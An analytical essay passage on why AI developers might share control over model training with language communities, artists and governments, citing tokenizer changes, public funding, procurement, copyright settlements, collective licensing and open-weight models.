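Developers also have reasons to share control, and some of these reasons have already affected how they train models. One is the chance to sell in more languages. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI changed how text is split into tokens, so that a sample of Gujarati needed 4.4 times fewer tokens and a sample of Hindi 2.9 times fewer. This made the model cheaper to use in those languages. Developers have to choose how to split text before pretraining, so the change is good evidence that OpenAI considered these languages when deciding how to train the model, but not that Gujarati speakers had any say or that the model portrays them more fairly.

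In 2023, 40 Icelandic-speaking volunteers helped train GPT-4 by giving feedback on its Icelandic, as part of a partnership between OpenAI and Iceland's government. Iceland is a tiny market, with fewer than 400,000 people, so the government's wish to preserve the language probably mattered more than sales.

Public funding has had a larger effect, since it supported the wide choice of languages in both BLOOM and Apertus. But a government can also fund a model that reflects only its own priorities, so public funding doesn't guarantee participation.

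The evidence for procurement rules is much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in autumn 2025, after the US order. The timing doesn't show that the order prompted them, and publishing a test doesn't change the training data. Procurement could have more influence if contracts required particular results, such as equal treatment of applicants who write in different dialects.

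Copyright claims have changed where developers get their text. According to court records, Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books, became less willing to train on them for legal reasons, and later bought and scanned printed books instead. This change gave authors no control over which books the company used. The copyright settlement pays about $3,000 per book but doesn't give authors a say in future models.

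Collective licensing could give developers a reason to share control, because a group can refuse to license its work unless the developer accepts its conditions. Suresh and colleagues describe UbuntuAI, a proposal for African artists to build a shared dataset, license it to developers and divide the income. The proposal was still exploratory when they wrote about it, so it illustrates what such a bargain might look like but is not evidence that developers would accept it.

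Open weights let people outside the original company make their own training decisions. AI Singapore, the publicly funded programme behind SEA-LION, chose the additional training text for its version of Llama without needing Meta's approval. It has since built another version on Alibaba's Qwen. The ability to switch gives such organisations some bargaining power, because a developer that wants others to build on its model has a reason to cover their languages well. But someone who wants a more prejudiced model can use open weights just as freely.
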